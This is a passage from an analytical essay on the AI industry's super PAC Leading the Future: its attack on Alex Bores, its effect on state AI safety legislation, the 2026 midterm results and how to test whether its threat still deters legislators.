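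In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explained. Leading members of both parties criticised it. But state legislators deciding whether to spend a session on an AI safety bill now had to consider that Congress might override their work.

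All this makes it difficult to attribute any decline in state AI laws to Leading the Future. A legislator who dropped a bill in January 2026 might have feared an expensive primary, a federal lawsuit, the loss of broadband money or wasted effort. Meta had also set up super PACs in 2025 to influence state elections, as Future Caucus reported, so a legislator who feared AI money could have been thinking of Meta's.

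The kinds of laws states passed were fairly consistent with a response to federal pressure. Babwah Brennen found a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and the first two were among the order's exceptions. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. He cautioned that chatbots and data centres would probably have attracted attention even without the order.

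The effect of the broadband threat is harder to detect. States without a new AI law by July had been allotted an average of $921 million of the money, compared with $742 million for states with one, as one would expect if the threat had worked. But California, which has a very large share, had not finished its session. Babwah Brennen expected it to join the states with a new law, and moving it to that group reverses the pattern, with averages of $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for states with one. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed several of the state's new AI bills by mid-September. As of June, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order.

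Utah remains the clearest case of federal pressure having an effect. The White House stopped a bill there with one sentence, without a lawsuit or an advertisement. Nobody has documented a comparable success for Leading the Future in a state legislature.

### Bills that nobody wrote

A legislator who is deterred from proposing a bill usually leaves no record of it. Suppose a state senator asks an aide in October 2025 to draft a bill like the RAISE Act, reads in November that Leading the Future is targeting Bores, and decides to work on housing instead. The bill is never introduced, so no tracker lists it, and the senator has no reason to tell a reporter that an industry group scared them. The lack of public admissions is therefore weak evidence that nobody was deterred.

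A rise in the number of AI bills also does not show whether the super PAC deterred lawmakers. The total could grow because chatbots were in the news, even if lawmakers held back from writing some safety bills. A legislator might also drop audits or a ban on unsafe releases from a bill before introducing it, and a tracker would count it the same as a stronger bill.

Comparing 2025 with 2026 cannot separate the super PAC's effect from that of Trump's order, which he signed 24 days after the group named Bores as its target. Comparing legislators within one state would work better, because the order threatened whole states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, while Leading the Future threatened individual politicians. Its threat should matter most to legislators planning to run for Congress.

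Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2025 20% of Democratic legislators in several states sponsored an AI safety bill, and that the share was the same among those who planned to run for higher office and those who didn't. In 2026 it falls to 16% among those staying where they are and to 8% among those running for Congress. Federal pressure, which both groups faced, could explain the four-point drop in the first group. The additional eight-point drop among the candidates would be much better evidence that they feared a super PAC. It makes sense to look only at Democrats, because an ambitious Republican also has to worry about losing Trump's support.

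Researchers could count sponsors instead of bills, since there are too few safety bills for useful statistics but the RAISE Act alone had 61 sponsors. They would still need to account for other differences between legislators. Those running for Congress have less time for legislation, and some sponsor popular bills to get attention, which would hide a deterrent effect. UC Davis researchers have been studying which features of state AI bills predict their passage and whether states influence their neighbours (*Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). That work could be used to estimate what legislators would have done without the attack.

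Requests for bill drafts would be more direct evidence. Nevada publishes a list of the drafts its legislators request, including those they never introduce. A fall in requests for AI safety bills, or a rise in requests that legislators later abandoned, would reveal some of what trackers miss. Nevada's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the 2027 list will be the first for a regular session since Leading the Future named Bores its first target.

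## Whether Leading the Future went on to attack other authors of AI bills

Bores was the only federal candidate that Leading the Future spent against in the 2026 elections. Its super PACs reported spending $8.2 million to defeat him and $29.4 million to support 49 other candidates, according to Citation Needed's totals from FEC filings. In November 2025 the group had promised to oppose others across the country, but it never named a second target for Congress.

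| Candidates | Number | Total spent | Average per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed: Alex Bores, a Democrat, who led the RAISE Act in the Assembly | 1 | $8.2m | $8.2m |
| Supported: Democrats | 16 | $10.6m | $0.7m |
| Supported: Republicans | 33 | $18.8m | $0.6m |

The network spent more than three times as much helping candidates as attacking one, but it spent nearly 14 times as much on Bores as on the average candidate it supported. Transformer's *Think Big*, which records spending by the affiliate of that name up to 1 December 2026, shows that the affiliate spent 43% of its money on Bores.

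At least two of the Democrats that Think Big supported had written AI bills. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York wrote the House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess the effects of automated decisions. Joseph Morelle, also of New York, wrote a bill against sexual deepfakes. Neither bill would have restricted the release of frontier models, and both Clarke and Morelle were sitting members of Congress whose goodwill was worth having. A legislator could conclude from this that the group tolerates many kinds of AI bill.

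The network also had few similar candidates to target. Among the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Bores and Scott Wiener were running for Congress. But it also did not target Abdul El-Sayed, whose AI plan went further than the RAISE Act. He won a competitive Senate race in Michigan, where a separate AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million on his Republican opponent, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

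Public First's network attacked more candidates than Leading the Future did, though with much less money. Transformer reported that the network spent $98,042 against Briscoe Cain, a Republican state legislator in Texas who lost a congressional primary. The network also spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost his seat in November.

### Friendly Democrats and safe seats

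In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats, all of whom wanted AI regulated: Ritchie Torres of New York, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Val Hoyle of Oregon. Axios reported that their reasons for wanting regulation included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Josh Vlasto said the group's candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework". Think Big eventually spent $1.1 million on Torres, $638,000 on Menendez and $292,000 on Hoyle.

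These endorsements showed other politicians that the group would accept regulation if it came from Congress, and showed it more clearly than the attack on Bores had. They came about a month before Bores lost, so his defeat cannot have prompted them.

The preference for likely winners went back even further. Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann each won their Texas primaries in March with more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded from those results that neither race had ever been close, but American Mission had still spent $511,025 on Steinmann and even more on Gober. Campaign Legal Center described the whole industry as "heaping money on candidates willing to champion their cause", regardless of party.

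After June the network largely kept out of close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge suggested that the New York primary may have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

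The network may have retreated in the autumn because attacking a candidate in a general election usually helps the other party, and the network wants friends in both. In a primary, it can oppose a Democrat without helping a Republican. The absence of another attack in the primaries, some of which came after New York's, is therefore stronger evidence that the network lost its nerve than the autumn retreat is.

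### State races

The group had promised to oppose policymakers in the states, but the plans it announced there were to support candidates. In April 2026 it endorsed 18 Republicans in legislative races across eight states and said a list of Democrats would follow, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026).

The 18 included the speakers of the Florida and Michigan Houses. A speaker has great influence over which bills get a vote, and a bill that would require safety plans and outside audits was pending in the Michigan House under Speaker Matt Hall. Backing a speaker could therefore protect the industry from a bill more cheaply than attacking the bill's sponsor, and without making the sponsor famous. There is no evidence that endorsing Hall affected the Michigan bill, which was not close to passing in June.

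Florida attracted the largest known sums. The network sent $3 million to a state committee called American Mission Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that it also pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican, become governor. The two sums may overlap. A governor can veto AI bills, so this money could also affect state law without an attack on any legislator.

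The FEC totals leave out spending on state races, which appears in each state's own records. No attack by the network on a state legislator is widely known, but the national press might have missed a few mailings in a small district. Bores was therefore certainly the only target among federal candidates and probably the only one anywhere.

### The November 2026 results

Anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Early reports put the network's spending on Graham at $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Citation Needed later put it at $5.2 million, including her primary runoff.

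Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom the network had helped in her North Carolina primary, also lost. Guardrails Alliance, which had defended Bores, spent $612,000 against her. Transformer reported that Gober and another Texas Republican, Tom Sell, won their seats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

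That would pay for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores, or for more than 60 campaigns of $300,000 each against state legislators. The network can still afford to carry out a threat, especially against people less well known than him.

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future was modeled, did worse on election night. When Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". The cryptocurrency industry then spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won. White (2026) argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their dominance had now shrunk.

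White is a critic of both industries, and a good year for Democrats helped Brown. Still, his victory showed legislators that even a successful attack need not end a career. That matters for Leading the Future because his 2024 defeat was the best-known example of what a technology super PAC could do to an opponent.

### What Vlasto, Brockman and Altman said

Unlike Fairshake after Brown's defeat, Vlasto did not claim credit for beating Bores. When Axios asked about the result, he spoke only of the candidates the group would continue to support. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an opponent of the group, offered an explanation: "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Vlasto had another reason to keep quiet, since the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act.

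Leading the Future's public message stayed mild. In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, an article on the group's second-quarter accounts, spokesman Jesse Hunt said its money would help in "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". His statement did not mention opponents.

By June, Greg Brockman had decided not to give Leading the Future more money. The super PAC had said that he and his wife would donate $50 million, half of it in 2026. In February it told *The New York Times* to expect the second $25 million by the end of March, but the money never came. In a message to OpenAI staff that the newspaper later obtained, Brockman wrote that the couple "have no plans to donate more at this time". He said he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Stan (2026), in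 *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Brockman wrote the message ten days after OpenAI's statement of 1 June and almost two weeks before Bores lost the primary, so he was not reacting to the result, although the story came out only on 30 September. He was responding to the trouble the super PAC was causing inside his company, where employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. In July, a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which later claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind.

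A threat to spend money depends on donors who will accept the consequences, and Brockman's message suggests that one of the largest donors would not. He wrote "at this time", so he may still give later. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given twice as much as the Brockmans, so the network's future depends more on them.

The missing $25 million may also help explain the gap between what the group said it had raised and what it reported. In April the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but its super PACs reported only about $81 million for the whole election cycle. The larger figure may have included promised gifts and money for its nonprofit. A politician who believed the announcement would have thought the group much better able to repeat the attack than its filings showed.

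According to Stan's paraphrase, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this on 5 October as an admission of failure. The paraphrase covers AI money in general, so it applies to the groups that spent $19 million on Bores as well as to those that attacked him. It also doesn't specify what the money was failing to do, and spending that fails to win over voters can still make legislators nervous.

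### A spent threat or a sufficient example

The lack of further attacks has two plausible explanations. The group may have found that attacking Bores wasn't worth it, in which case its threat has lost credibility. Or the attack may have frightened enough legislators that the group didn't need a second one.

In Kreps and Wilson's model of the chain store, a chain may have stopped fighting either because it has scared off its rivals or because it is no longer willing to fight. To tell which, an observer has to look at what happened when someone challenged the chain.

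Several people challenged Leading the Future after it named Bores as its first target. Mary Edly-Allen filed a bill requiring outside audits in Illinois, Andrew Gounardes tried to restore such a requirement in New York, and Wiener and El-Sayed ran for Congress while calling for strict federal rules. The group is not known to have spent anything against them. It had a possible reason to hold back in each case. For example, OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, and opposing El-Sayed would have meant taking sides between the parties. But a legislator who considered these cases together would see that the group had attacked only under unusual conditions, which favours the view that the threat has weakened.

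The argument that one example was enough depends on legislators whose reactions are harder to observe. A little-known legislator may remember that Bores lost and that the group still has $20 million. The network's behaviour since June also roughly fits Chamon and Kaplan's theory of campaign contributions, in which a group gives modest sums to friends and discourages everyone else with a large reserve. But any cautious super PAC with money left over would look the same, so the pattern is weak evidence that the reserve is frightening anyone.

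For well-known candidates with rich allies, lost credibility is the better explanation, but the evidence doesn't settle the question for state legislators whom no rival group has promised to defend. The 2027 legislative sessions should provide more evidence, since most state legislatures meet early in the year and their members will be deciding whether to risk an attack in the 2028 primaries.

| What to watch in 2027 | If the threat has lost credibility | If one example was enough |
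|---|---|---|
| **Who leads AI safety bills** | Legislators planning to run for Congress lead them as readily as their colleagues | Those legislators leave the bills to colleagues who are staying put |
| **What the first drafts contain** | More drafts include outside audits or limits on releasing models | Most drafts ask only for what California already requires |
| **How sponsors treat the group's opposition** | They publicise it and use it to raise money | They quietly amend or withdraw their bills |
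| **What the group does** | It names a new target to restore its reputation, or gives up attacks and only supports friends | It keeps its reserve and has little need to name anyone |

Many strict bills would not be enough to show that the threat had failed, because legislators will also be responding to the Democrats' victory, voters' anger about data centres and the industry's acceptance of audits in Illinois. The first row of the table is the most useful test, since those changes should affect ambitious legislators and their colleagues alike.

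Leading the Future named Bores as a target seven months before his primary. If it follows the same schedule, it would name its next target between the summer and the end of 2027, after most legislatures have adjourned. Sponsors will have to decide whether to file their AI bills without knowing if the group intends to attack anyone again.
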